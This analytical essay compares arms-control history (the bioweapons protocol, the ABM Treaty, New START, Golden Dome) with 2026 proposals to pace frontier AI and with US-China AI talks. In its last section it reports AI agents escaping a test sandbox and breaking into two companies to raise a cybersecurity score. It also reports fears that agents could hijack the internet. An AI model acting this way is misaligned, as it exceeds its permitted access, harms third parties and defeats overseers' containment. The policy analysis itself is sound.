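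The Clinton administration is a useful comparison because it started the secret research and negotiated the protocol. Harris, who coordinated its biological weapons policy, later wrote that it would have "embraced" the agreement, but Secretary of State Colin Powell claimed the Clinton administration would probably have reached the same conclusion as the Bush administration. If Harris was right, secret biodefense projects were not enough to make a government refuse inspections. But this is weaker evidence than it seems, because the Pentagon had not told the Clinton White House about the Nevada factory, and officials said nobody had briefed Clinton on any of the projects.

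Some opponents thought the protocol had little value even without the risk to biodefense. Lacey told Congress that no protocol could make the convention verifiable and that better intelligence would do more good. Alan Zelicoff, a scientist at Sandia National Laboratories who wrote *An Impractical Protocol*, accused junior staff in the Clinton White House of trying to suppress the results of American mock inspections. *The BWC Protocol* (Ward 2004) argues that the talks would have reached an impasse even without the American rejection, because some governments wanted to weaken the convention.

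American officials' low opinion of inspections probably mattered more than biodefense alone. The United States had already won many exemptions for its laboratories and could have demanded more, but Mahley rejected the text "even with changes". Officials who saw almost no benefit in inspections could justify refusing them over even a small risk to biodefense. The exemptions sought for biodefense had also helped make inspections less useful, since a cheater could use every exemption that protected an American laboratory.

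### How this differed from missile defense

Mahley said that the United States fully supported the ban on biological weapons, and the country had given up its own such weapons three decades earlier. Supporters of SDI had hoped that a shield would make it unnecessary to depend on arms control or retaliation, but the Bush administration did not argue that vaccines made the ban unnecessary. However, US defenses against biological weapons were an obstacle to checking whether other countries were complying.

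In the Builder and Rival example, Builder refuses a deal only if it thinks its defense has a good chance of working. The objection to inspections did not depend on such confidence, because even a mediocre biodefense program has gaps that its owner would want to hide. So better evidence about whether the vaccines worked would not have removed the objection. Other defenses that depend on knowing how to attack, such as AI tools that find software flaws, could create the same difficulty.

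### Verification talks since 2001

In the autumn of 2001, anthrax sent through the US mail killed five people. Harris had hoped the attacks would change the administration's mind, but at a review conference that November the head of the US delegation, John Bolton, declared the protocol "dead". He offered nine voluntary measures instead, including criminal laws against biological weapons and tighter control of dangerous germs. On the last day the United States demanded an end to the negotiating group's mandate, and Tóth suspended the conference for a year to keep it from failing completely. When it resumed, members agreed only to meet in each of the next three years, as Sims (2003) recounts in *Biological Disarmament Diplomacy in The Doldrums*.

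Verification returned to the formal agenda only in 2022, when members set up a working group on strengthening the convention. By the end of the group's August 2026 session, delegates had agreed or nearly agreed on 93.5 percent of a draft report, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). The verification section still dealt with which topics future discussions might cover. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that the whole process "risks imploding" without an agreement in December.

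The group's last scheduled session opened in Geneva on December 7, 2026. Secretary-General António Guterres told delegates in a video message that the convention still had no way to verify compliance (*UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons*, The Brussels Times, 2026).

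## From the 2002 treaty withdrawal to Golden Dome

The ABM Treaty barred nationwide defenses against strategic ballistic missiles but did not define which missiles were strategic. The omission began to matter after the 1991 Gulf War, in which Iraq fired dozens of short-range Scud missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia. The United States wanted better theater defenses, which protect troops and allies from shorter-range missiles. Russia feared that the most capable of these defenses could also shoot down its long-range missiles.

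### The 1997 attempt to define a legal defense

In 1972 the shortest-range missile that both the United States and the Soviet Union treated as strategic was a Soviet submarine missile with a range of 1,400 kilometers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements*. By the 1990s China had a regional missile with a range of 3,500 kilometers, so an interceptor built to stop it might be illegal by the 1972 standard.

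Negotiators tried to use speed to decide which interceptors the treaty covered, since a missile has to fly faster to travel farther. The United States proposed covering an interceptor only if tests had shown that it could destroy a target moving faster than 5 kilometers per second. Long-range missiles reach at least 7. Russia cared about what an interceptor could do, tested or not, and wanted the treaty to cover any interceptor that itself flew faster than 3 kilometers per second. The US Army's most advanced theater system, at about 2.8, would have been just under Russia's limit, but two options for a Navy system would have exceeded it.

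On September 26, 1997, the United States, Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine signed a compromise. It allowed theater interceptors slower than 3 kilometers per second as long as nobody tested them against targets that flew faster than 5 kilometers per second or farther than 3,500 kilometers. Faster interceptors had the same test limits, but each government would decide for itself whether they complied with the ABM Treaty. In the Standing Consultative Commission's *Second Agreed Statement* (1997), the five countries also promised not to develop, test or deploy theater interceptors in space.

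The compromise left the most contentious systems to each side's judgment, and it did not satisfy Americans who disliked the treaty itself. In 1995, 13 Republican senators had told President Bill Clinton that a Cold War treaty should not be the cornerstone of US security policy. Some critics had hoped the treaty would lapse when the Soviet Union dissolved, but a companion agreement named Russia and three other former Soviet republics as the treaty's new members. The Heritage Foundation's *The Clinton Administration's Dangerous ABM Agreements* warned that these four could outvote the United States on how to interpret the treaty. Clinton's officials replied that the four had different interests and would not always vote together.

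Clinton planned to send the 1997 agreements to the Senate once Russia had ratified START II. That 1993 treaty would have cut each side to 3,000 to 3,500 strategic warheads and banned land-based missiles with multiple warheads. Russia approved START II and the 1997 agreements in the spring of 2000, but it made START II conditional on the ABM Treaty remaining in force. The US Senate never approved the 1997 agreements, according to the Arms Control Association, a US advocacy group.

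### The withdrawal and SORT

On December 13, 2001, President George W. Bush gave Russia six months' notice that the United States would leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. He wanted defenses against terrorists and "rogue states", and he denied that leaving would harm Russian security. In *Remarks Announcing the United States Withdrawal From the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty*, he also repeated a pledge to cut the US arsenal to between 1,700 and 2,200 deployed warheads. Vladimir Putin called the withdrawal a mistake, but said in *Russian President Vladimir Putin's response to the U.S. decision to withdraw* (2001) that it did not threaten Russia, which had long been able to penetrate missile defenses.

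Goldblat (2002) pointed out in *The 2002 Treaty on Strategic Offensive Reductions* that the United States and Russia signed a new agreement despite the withdrawal, which some people had predicted would end nuclear arms control between them. Bush and Putin concluded the Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty (SORT) on May 24, 2002, about three weeks before the withdrawal took effect. It limited each side to 2,200 strategic warheads by the end of 2012.

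Russia had asked for a statement in SORT that US defenses would not undermine Russia's deterrent. The United States refused, and the two governments moved the subject to a separate declaration on exchanging information and possible joint research, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Arms Control*. SORT was also a very weak treaty. It did not define a strategic warhead or add any inspections. Both sides could store the warheads they removed, and the limit was due to expire on the day it took effect.

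Russia had good reasons to sign anyway. Its missiles were aging, most analysts thought it could not afford the force that START II allowed, and it had itself proposed a limit of 1,500 warheads. Unlike Rival in the earlier example, Russia could not have built many more missiles, so refusing a cap would have gained it little. Its leaders also doubted that the United States would have a serious missile defense soon. *U.S. Withdraws From ABM Treaty; Global Response Muted* (Boese, 2002) reports that Defense Minister Sergei Ivanov called US defenses "virtual" in June 2002.

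On June 14, the day after the withdrawal took effect, Russia declared that START II no longer bound it. Boese (2002), in *Russia Declares Itself No Longer Bound by START II*, considered the declaration more symbolic than substantive because START II had never entered into force. But Russia was now free to keep its multiple-warhead missiles. In July 2009 it still had 104 SS-18s with ten warheads each and 120 SS-19s with six, a total of 1,760 warheads. START II would have eliminated the SS-18s and left at most 105 SS-19s with one warhead each. The withdrawal was only partly to blame for the loss of these limits, since the Senate might never have approved the 1997 agreements that Russia expected along with START II.

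The United States gained less from withdrawing than its officials had hoped. In an article reprinted in the Acronym Institute's *US Withdrawal from ABM Treaty/Russia Withdrawal from START II, June 13/14* (2002), Deputy Secretary of Defense Paul Wolfowitz promised layered defenses, including sea-based interceptors and an airborne laser. Senator Jack Reed objected that the technologies the treaty prohibited were "mere concepts that are years away". By 2026 the country had 44 ground-based interceptors against long-range missiles. The ABM Treaty had allowed 100, though not for defending the whole country.

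Wolfowitz was also confident that leaving the treaty would not cause an arms race with Russia. He was right for well over a decade, as measured by the number of deployed warheads, but Russia continued to work on new ways to deliver them.

### Russia's new delivery systems

On March 1, 2018, Putin presented several new nuclear weapons in his annual address and described them as Russia's answer to the American withdrawal. TASS's *Russia makes rapid headway in making new strategic weapons* quotes him asking what Russia had done "apart from protests and warnings". According to the Arms Control Association's *New Russian Weapons Raise Arms Race Fears*, the weapons included a heavy missile called Sarmat, a nuclear-powered cruise missile, an underwater drone and two hypersonic weapons. The drone would avoid missile defenses altogether, and the cruise missile could fly around them.

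The explanation is plausible, but Putin had other reasons to show the weapons. He was weeks from a presidential election, and many Russians had expected a campaign speech, according to The Moscow Times' *Nuclear Weapons and Economic Woes* (2018). The Kennan Institute, a Washington center for research on Russia, estimated that the weapons took up more than 30 percent of the address. Some of the technology also predated the withdrawal, since the Soviet Union had worked on gliding warheads as part of its response to SDI.

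Russia did not need the new weapons to defeat the defenses that existed in 2018, as Putin's own statement in 2001 implied. RAND's *New START’s Expiration Will Make the World Less Safe* (2026) questions whether Russia can build the new weapons in useful numbers, and whether they change the balance at all, given how many ordinary ballistic missiles Russia has. They make more sense as a hedge against a much larger future American defense. They may also have been a way to gain prestige.

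### New START and the 44 interceptors

In 2010 Presidents Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed New START, which restored the detailed inspections that SORT lacked. It capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. In the preamble, both governments recognized an "interrelationship" between offensive and defensive arms and agreed that it would matter more as arsenals shrank. They added that the defenses they had at the time did not undermine either side's offensive forces (Liang and Kimball, *New START on the Brink*, 2026).

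New START's preamble was not binding, and the treaty's only binding limit on missile defense was a ban on converting launchers for offensive missiles into launchers for interceptors, or the reverse. The US military had no plans to do either, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington research group. Obama could therefore tell the Senate that he had not restricted missile defense, while Medvedev could point to the preamble's link between offensive and defensive weapons. The word "current" in the preamble gave Russia grounds to object if American defenses improved.

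| Treaty | Warhead limit for each side | Treatment of missile defense | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| START II (1993) | 3,000 to 3,500 | Russia tied it to the ABM Treaty | Never took effect |
| SORT (2002) | 1,700 to 2,200 | Separate declaration on cooperation | In force 2003 to 2011 |
| New START (2010) | 1,550 deployed | Preamble, and a ban on converting launchers | In force 2011 to 2026 |

Even if all 44 American interceptors hit their targets, a Russian attack with 1,550 warheads would get 1,506 through. *What comes after New START?*, from CISAC, a security research center at Stanford University, also says that Russian and Chinese missiles could easily overwhelm the existing system. It says both governments worry more about what might follow that system. A treaty can last 15 years, and a new missile may take about as long to develop, so they have to plan for the defenses the United States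 could have by then. Washington has offered them no assurance about those future defenses, and in its 2019 Missile Defense Review, the first Trump administration ruled out any limit on defenses against rogue states.

China has more reason to worry than Russia because it has fewer missiles. If China had only 30 single-warhead missiles left after an American first strike, 44 interceptors would be a serious problem, whereas Russia would probably have hundreds of warheads left.

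### What Golden Dome is supposed to do

On January 27, 2025, President Donald Trump ordered a defense against missile attacks "from peer, near-peer, and rogue adversaries". Earlier administrations had said their defenses were not aimed at Russia. Trump soon named the project Golden Dome, and in May he said it would cost $175 billion and be complete in three years, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost*.

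The Congressional Budget Office, which gives Congress nonpartisan cost estimates, reached a very different figure in May 2026. It estimated that building and running a missile defense system for 20 years would cost $1.2 trillion. The system would have four layers of defenses, several thousand satellites, half a dozen sites for stopping intercontinental missiles, and 35 regional sites against cruise and hypersonic missiles. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Russia or China could still overwhelm it, and some missiles would hit their targets.

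General Michael Guetlein, who runs the program, puts the cost at $185 billion over ten years, or $18.5 billion a year. The budget office's estimate of $1.2 trillion covers twenty years, which is $60 billion a year, or about three times as much. The two estimates also describe different systems. The budget office called its design "one illustrative approach", according to PBS (2026), and did not claim to be pricing the Pentagon's plan. Guetlein complained to lawmakers that outside groups simply multiply the cost of older systems, as Michigan Public's *Trump's proposed 'Golden Dome' estimated to cost $1.2 trillion* (2026) reports. But the Pentagon had refused the budget office's requests for briefings, so it is partly responsible for any errors.

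In September 2026 Guetlein explained how his plan differed from the order. The program would give priority to defense against attacks by rogue states and "decapitation", a surprise attack meant to kill a country's leaders, according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). He described two stages:

- By 2028, the Pentagon would connect existing defenses to protect against these two kinds of attack.
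- By 2035, it would add newer technology, including directed-energy weapons, better sensors and communications, and quantum devices.

This is much less than a shield against all Russian and Chinese missiles, at least until 2028. The lower cost estimate is more believable, but only because the first stage would do less.

### Interceptors in space

DefenseScoop (2026) reports that space-based interceptors account for more than half of the budget office's estimate. They are expensive because a satellite in low orbit spends most of its time out of reach of any particular launch site, and an interceptor meant to hit a missile while its engines are burning has only a few minutes to get there.

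If one in 500 orbiting interceptors is close enough to reach a missile when it takes off, the defender needs 500 in orbit to stop one missile, even if interceptors never miss. Stopping ten missiles launched together from the same area takes 5,000, and each missile the attacker adds there requires another 500. This ratio is far worse for the defender than the two interceptors per warhead in the earlier ground-based example, although stopping a missile early also destroys all its warheads and decoys.

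The tests are still at an early stage. In August 2026 Guetlein announced that 12 contractors had passed the first of four milestones in a prize competition. In ground tests, they had sent data from sensors to interceptors and demonstrated propulsion systems, though the requirements varied by company. Flight tests are due to begin in 2027, when contractors will try to launch an interceptor to a chosen point in space, which is much easier than hitting a missile. Each team that succeeds will receive $126 million.

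Guetlein has not committed to building the full constellation. According to The Cipher Brief, he told Congress that if intercepting missiles from space is not "affordable and scalable", "we will not produce it". Funding may also become harder to get. Congress provided $5.6 billion for space-based interceptors in 2025, but in September 2026 the Senate majority leader, John Thune, indicated that a further $18 billion for Golden Dome was unlikely. Trump's party then lost control of Congress in the November elections.

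### Protection, leverage and the technical critique

Golden Dome's supporters argue that it would limit the damage from an attack and reassure allies that the United States would defend them even at risk to its own territory. They also expect rivals to spend heavily on countermeasures, conclude that attacking is pointless, and turn to diplomacy. Asia Times describes this argument, which supporters model on SDI, but rejects it.

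Missile defense is easiest to justify against North Korea or an accidental launch, when there would be few missiles to stop. The physicists Frederick Lamb and Laura Grego doubt that the technology would work even then. *Golden Dome* (Lamb and Grego, 2025) found that the United States had spent almost $500 billion on missile defense over 70 years without showing that any system could intercept a single warhead in a real nuclear attack. Interceptors have hit targets in tests, but a real attacker would choose the time and could use decoys. Lamb and Grego consider a comprehensive system "almost certainly technically infeasible".

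Grego works for the Union of Concerned Scientists, which has long criticized missile defense. But the budget office, which has no such history, also concluded that Russia or China could overwhelm the full system. That conclusion does much less to weaken the case for the 2028 plan, which does not depend on stopping a full Russian or Chinese attack. An honest case for that plan would have to rest on a modest chance of stopping a few missiles, which might still be worth a lot if one were headed for a city.

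In *The Golden Dome Proposal is Destabilizing and Dangerous*, Lamb and Grego (2026) also argue that a defense can be both useless and dangerous, since rivals respond to what they think it might become. They expect the program's large budget and ambitious goal to lead Russia and China to deploy more warheads, gliding weapons and ways to attack satellites. They add that interceptors aimed at missiles in their first minutes of flight would leave little time for human judgment in a crisis. The history since 2002 partly supports them. Russia developed new delivery systems, but it also reduced its deployed warheads while the American defense remained small. A large constellation in orbit would be a harder test of that restraint.

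The narrower aim announced in September could make Golden Dome less threatening. A defense that keeps a country's leaders alive helps them retaliate, and the ABM Treaty allowed each side a defensive site around its capital. However, rivals would have to trust the United States not to expand the system beyond that aim, and the plan for 2035 gives them little reason for that trust.

CISAC suggests that Trump would probably have to discuss Golden Dome's scale, pace and types of interceptors to interest Moscow and Beijing in negotiations. In a joint statement in May 2025, Russia and China called the program deeply destabilizing and objected to weapons in space. But neither has yet offered concessions in return for limits on it, as Gorbachev did for limits on SDI, and the United States has not proposed any limits for them to bargain over.

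### How New START expired

New START was already weakened when Trump returned to office. In February 2023 Putin had suspended inspections and data exchanges over American support for Ukraine, although he said Russia would still observe the numerical limits. The treaty could not be extended again, but on September 22, 2025, Putin offered to keep to the limits for a year after it expired if the United States did the same. He warned that interceptors in space could undo the arrangement, but he did not ask Trump to cancel Golden Dome first.

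Trump called the offer a "good idea" but never formally answered it, and the treaty expired on February 5, 2026. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that American and Russian officials had discussed an informal six-month extension in Abu Dhabi. Trump said he wanted a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty" instead. The next day Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's top arms control official, set out two priorities: covering all Russian nuclear weapons, including short-range ones that New START left out, and dealing with the rapid growth of China's arsenal.

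China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, replied that his country would not join disarmament negotiations "at this stage", saying the United States and Russia had to make cuts first. He urged the United States to accept the Russian offer and called the country the "culprit" for a worsening arms race. Russian and Chinese officials had met in Beijing to discuss arms control two days before the treaty expired. On February 11 Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov said that Russia would continue to observe the old limits as long as the United States did not exceed them.

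### The Shenzhen meeting

On November 19, 2026, Trump, Putin and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping met for 80 minutes in Shenzhen, China. Trump wanted to discuss nuclear weapons and told the others that giving them up was "not an easy thing to do". In a joint declaration, the three leaders repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". They also promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, but set no timetable and announced no arms control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

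This was a small result, because the three countries had already made the same statement about nuclear war with Britain and France in 2022, and had at that time also endorsed the goal of a world without nuclear weapons. The five have discussed nuclear matters since 2010 without agreeing on any limits, according to *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (Arms Control Association, 2026). *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (Croucher, 2026) lists UN reform, fuel supplies, immunity from international courts and the danger of nuclear war as points of agreement, but not missile defense. Still, the summit was the first among the three countries, and Xi had endorsed a dialogue on nuclear risks.

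### How far missile defense explains the lack of limits

Missile defense probably had little to do with the loss of the limits in February 2026. Eight months after Trump ordered Golden Dome, Russia offered to keep the limits for another year. The offer was fairly safe for Russia, because the extension would have ended before the first stage of the defense was ready, and Putin could have dropped it sooner.

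The United States let the offer lapse, and its officials gave reasons other than Golden Dome. They wanted limits to include China, whose arsenal has grown from about 250 warheads in 2015 to 600. RAND notes that American planners increasingly worry about having to deter Russia and China together. A treaty with Russia alone would restrict the United States while China continued to build. DiNanno also raised the possibility of deploying warheads from storage. If officials had expected a shield to make limits unnecessary, they would have had less reason to talk about adding warheads. Some may still have valued the freedom to build both a shield and more warheads, but there is little public evidence that confidence in Golden Dome decided the matter.

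Making China's participation a condition was likely to prevent any agreement, as Chatham House's *The US and Russia’s nuclear weapons treaty is set to expire* (2026) warned ten days before the treaty expired. China had already refused to join talks in 2020, well before Golden Dome, and the American negotiator put Chinese flags beside the empty chairs. China's stated reason, that its arsenal is much smaller, is hard to dismiss. The United States has about 3,700 warheads and Russia 4,300. Even if China reached the 1,000 that the Pentagon expects by 2030, it would have roughly a quarter as many as either. American missile defenses may be one reason for China's buildup, but most of the growth since 2015 came before Trump's order.

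The war in Ukraine explains the loss of inspections better than the loss of limits. In 2023 Putin demanded that the United States stop supporting Ukraine, and that Britain and France be included in arms control, before he would fully implement New START again. When he offered in 2025 to keep the treaty's limits, the war was still going on, but he did not make ending American support a condition. However, the offer did not include inspections, which a lasting treaty would need.

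Missile defense would matter much more in a longer treaty. Russia might accept a one-year cap while Golden Dome consists mostly of plans and ground tests, but a ten-year cap signed in 2027 would still be in force after the second stage is due. Moscow would then want limits on interceptors in space, or at least the right to leave if the United States deployed them. It sought a similar right with START I in 1991. Washington could probably offer the right to leave without giving up any part of the program.

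## The 2026 proposals to slow frontier AI and the US-China talks

The United States and China have no agreement limiting the capabilities of the AI systems either may build. In 2026 employees and leaders of the main American AI companies began asking for ways to slow development, and President Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI at three summits. The two governments have set up a way to discuss AI incidents and endorsed some general principles, but they have not negotiated anything like the numerical limits in START I or New START.

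### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) had escaped from a locked testing environment. The agents reached the open internet and broke into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

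A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published a short statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of frontier AI capabilities without stopping it. Senior executives were among the signatories (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories wrote that the companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that no company or country wanted to slow down alone. They asked the US government to back international work on the "technical and governance tools" needed to deliberately slow automated AI development (Communicate Online, *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*).

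The request was cautious. According to The Decoder, the signatories wanted only the ability to slow down if necessary, not a pause, and they disagreed about much else. Someone who thought a slowdown would never be needed could still have signed. That probably helped the letter win support from both OpenAI and Anthropic, whose endorsements the blogger thezvi reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

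Axios compares the companies' situation to a prisoner's dilemma. In the standard version, each company most wants to keep racing while its rival slows down, and least wants to slow down alone. So each does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer a joint slowdown to a joint race. The companies would need a penalty for breaking the deal as well as better monitoring, because a company that saw its rival slow down would otherwise take the chance to pull ahead.

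But a company that fears disaster enough may prefer a joint slowdown even to winning the race. Its main worry is then slowing down alone, and good evidence that its rivals are also slowing down may be enough to reassure it. The companies' public statements fit this second description better, though such statements are easy to make.

On September 4 the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws called on all frontier laboratories to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately, without waiting for the federal government. In their letter, published by the New York State Assembly (2026), they said the laboratories should work together until progress on alignment and safety had "demonstrably surpassed" the race for capabilities. Restraint would end once safety was ahead, which would give the companies a reason to invest in alignment but also a reason to declare success early. The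 plan's effect would depend largely on who decided that safety was ahead and how they decided it.

### Amodei's three steps

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, signed the July letter and published a more detailed plan in September. He thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026), he says he wants one now because AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and because the OpenAI incident had shown how a group of agents could pursue a goal nobody had intended. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar group might be able to take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

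His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. They check whether the company is keeping its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trains its models as well as the finished models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress".
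3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, while taking seriously the difficulty of verifying compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for other companies, and has since begun working with embedded evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that banking regulators sometimes place inside banks. An independent evaluator can confirm that a company is keeping a promise without revealing the company's training methods to competitors, which eases the conflict between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman found in arms control. Rival governments would find this much harder to arrange. Washington and Beijing would need evaluators whom neither suspected of spying, and access to known companies would not reveal a secret government project.

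### The November outline for legislation

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026) set out five principles for a US law. Companies would have to assess their models' risks, undergo tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also pace frontier development as a whole and set speed limits to keep AI development from turning into full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then build better ones still. Amodei's proposals include government power to block risky training and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one.

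Suppose a company takes 120 days to build each new model and then has to wait 75 days before using it to develop the next. If no useful work happened during the wait, each generation would take 195 days, and progress would be about 38 percent slower. A rival that was one generation behind and did not wait would catch up in about 312 days. In practice the slowdown would be smaller, since engineers could keep working with the older model. Even without that work, five waits would add up to only about a year. Amodei had written in September that an extra "year or two" could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, so the wait is only a small part of the slowdown he wanted.

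Amodei opposes stopping AI development altogether. He considers this infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because the technology could bring great benefits. He also believes companies can build it safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In May, after meeting Xi in Beijing, Trump said they had talked about "possibly working together for guardrails" on AI. Asked what kind, he answered, "Standard guardrails that we talk about all the time," according to The Star's *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia's chips with Xi* (2026).

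Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent suggested that a first agreement might be a protocol on best practices to keep AI models away from "nonstate actors". *President Trump's AI Leadership is winning support*, published by the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, quotes his remarks and cites a poll in which 77 percent of respondents favored a deal with China to keep terrorists from using AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons. This is probably the easiest kind of agreement to reach, because it would mainly restrain third parties and the two governments could continue to race each other.

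Trump seemed to want even less when Xi visited Washington in September. He said that AI would be a big topic at the summit but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is", and that China's position was the same (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026). The two governments still announced a regular dialogue and a channel for handling AI incidents. They took two further steps in November, when Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on the day of their three-way summit with Putin.

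| Step | What the two sides agreed | What remains undefined |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue (September) | To discuss the risks and benefits of AI, with a meeting by November | Whether limits on AI will be on the agenda |
| Incident channel (September) | To communicate about AI incidents | Which incidents count, and what each side must report |
| "Minimum guardrails" (November) | That some guardrails would be good to have | What "minimum" means |
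| Military decisions (November) | That humans should be involved | Which decisions count, and how much a human must do |

A White House fact sheet, described in Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), provides the details of the dialogue and channel. The fact sheet said China had agreed to use "super intelligence," Trump's preferred term for AI. China's Foreign Ministry confirmed the dialogue and the channel in a one-page statement with few details, according to *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by Fortune.

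The channel could still be useful. If AI agents broke into Chinese networks without orders, much as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Beijing might mistake the intrusion for a deliberate American attack. A quick explanation could prevent retaliation if Beijing believed it. The two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries.

The November guardrails are vaguer. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump told NBC he and Xi thought it was good to have at least minimum guardrails but had not discussed how to define them. It also reports that he spoke out against strong regulation of AI the same day.

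Bessent described the military understanding on CNBC the next day. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, and later that no "major military operation" should begin without a human (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Reuters via AsiaOne, 2026). The second version is much narrower and would probably let an automated system shoot down a missile or block a cyberattack without human approval, whereas the first might not. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how the understanding will work.

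None of these measures limits the training, computing power or capabilities of frontier models, or the use of AI to build more AI, and none provides for inspections. The military understanding comes closest to a restraint agreement, but it covers how armed forces use AI and does not limit what either country builds.

The United States restricts China's computing power by controlling exports of advanced chips. On November 16, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, it tightened these controls and extended them to chips that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centers. The controls slow China without limiting the United States, so they are not a restraint agreement, and they may make one harder to reach. In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, Ng (2026) quotes the consultant George Chen as saying that progress is much easier on agricultural trade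 than on AI and chip controls.

### The main objections to slowing down

American leaders most often object that the United States could lose to China. "Whoever wins with AI wins," Trump told reporters in September while playing down the need for a slowdown, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). Amodei, who supports pacing, also warned that Chinese companies could eventually pull ahead and create a "significant national security risk".

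This is a good argument against slowing down alone, but it is much weaker against a verified slowdown by both countries, which would leave the American lead roughly where it is. China might refuse such a deal because it would preserve that lead. Amodei wants pacing to preserve the US lead, and the international coordination he proposes would leave American export controls in place. If Chinese leaders expect to catch up, they would be giving up more than the United States would. Their position would resemble Rival's in the earlier example, when Builder offered a deal that capped Rival's missiles but did not limit Builder's defense.

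Public statements by Chinese leaders and scholars show little sign of this objection. In Washington, Xi spoke of ensuring that AI is "always under human control". An article from Fudan University (2026), published after the May summit, called the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI promising. Both statements are general, and neither commits China to limits. Trump's claim that Beijing also wanted to leave AI where it was may be accurate, but he had an interest in making it.

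Trump and Bessent have also worried that regulation would harm the economy. In a July interview Trump said, "you need some guardrails, but you want to do as little as possible." Subramanian explains in *Trump says he wants AI guardrails, but 'as little as possible'* that Trump wanted to avoid burdens that might hamper American companies competing with China. In May, according to Gizmodo, Bessent told Reuters that the administration did not want to "stifle innovation". Officials mostly describe the economic harm as falling behind, so it is hard to separate from competition. An agreement that bound both countries would reduce that part of the harm, but it would still delay medical and economic benefits.

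Verification is a problem even for people who want an agreement. A government can count missile silos from space, but photographs of a data center do not show whether its computers are training a dangerous model or serving ordinary customers. Progress can also come from better software, which researchers can develop and copy in secret. This problem is most serious for Amodei's third step. It is smaller within one country, where a government could require companies to admit evaluators, as he proposes.

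Antitrust law could hinder Amodei's second step, since it generally forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they produce. He acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. Congress could remove this obstacle by mandating the slowdown or granting an exemption, so it is more a reason to involve the government than to reject pacing.

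Others distrust the companies' motives. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies shape rules to benefit themselves. The charge has some merit, because large companies can more easily afford audits and risk assessments than small ones, and rules that slowed everyone could protect the current leaders. However, a limit on using much stronger models to build the next generation would mostly affect the companies that have them, including Anthropic. Distrust of the companies can also be an argument for stricter rules, such as placing outside evaluators inside them.

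Some critics doubt that the danger is serious enough to justify a slowdown. Improve the News, a site that summarizes competing views, describes the argument that fears of disaster rest on assumptions that real AI systems have already disproved. A related view is that researchers have nearly solved alignment. The July incident makes the first argument less convincing, though breaking into two companies is far from a catastrophe. The analysts ABC News interviewed disagreed about how likely a catastrophe is.

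American officials have been open to some safety measures. According to Amodei, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence favors industry-wide steps similar to embedded evaluators. But evaluators are much easier to accept than a slower pace, because they need not delay anything.

### Has anyone refused restraint because a defense is coming?

No American or Chinese official appears to have publicly refused limits on AI on the grounds that a future defense would make them unnecessary. Trump has cited competition with China and the burden of regulation. Sacks has challenged the companies' motives. Xi has spoken of human control but has not mentioned a defense in his reported remarks.

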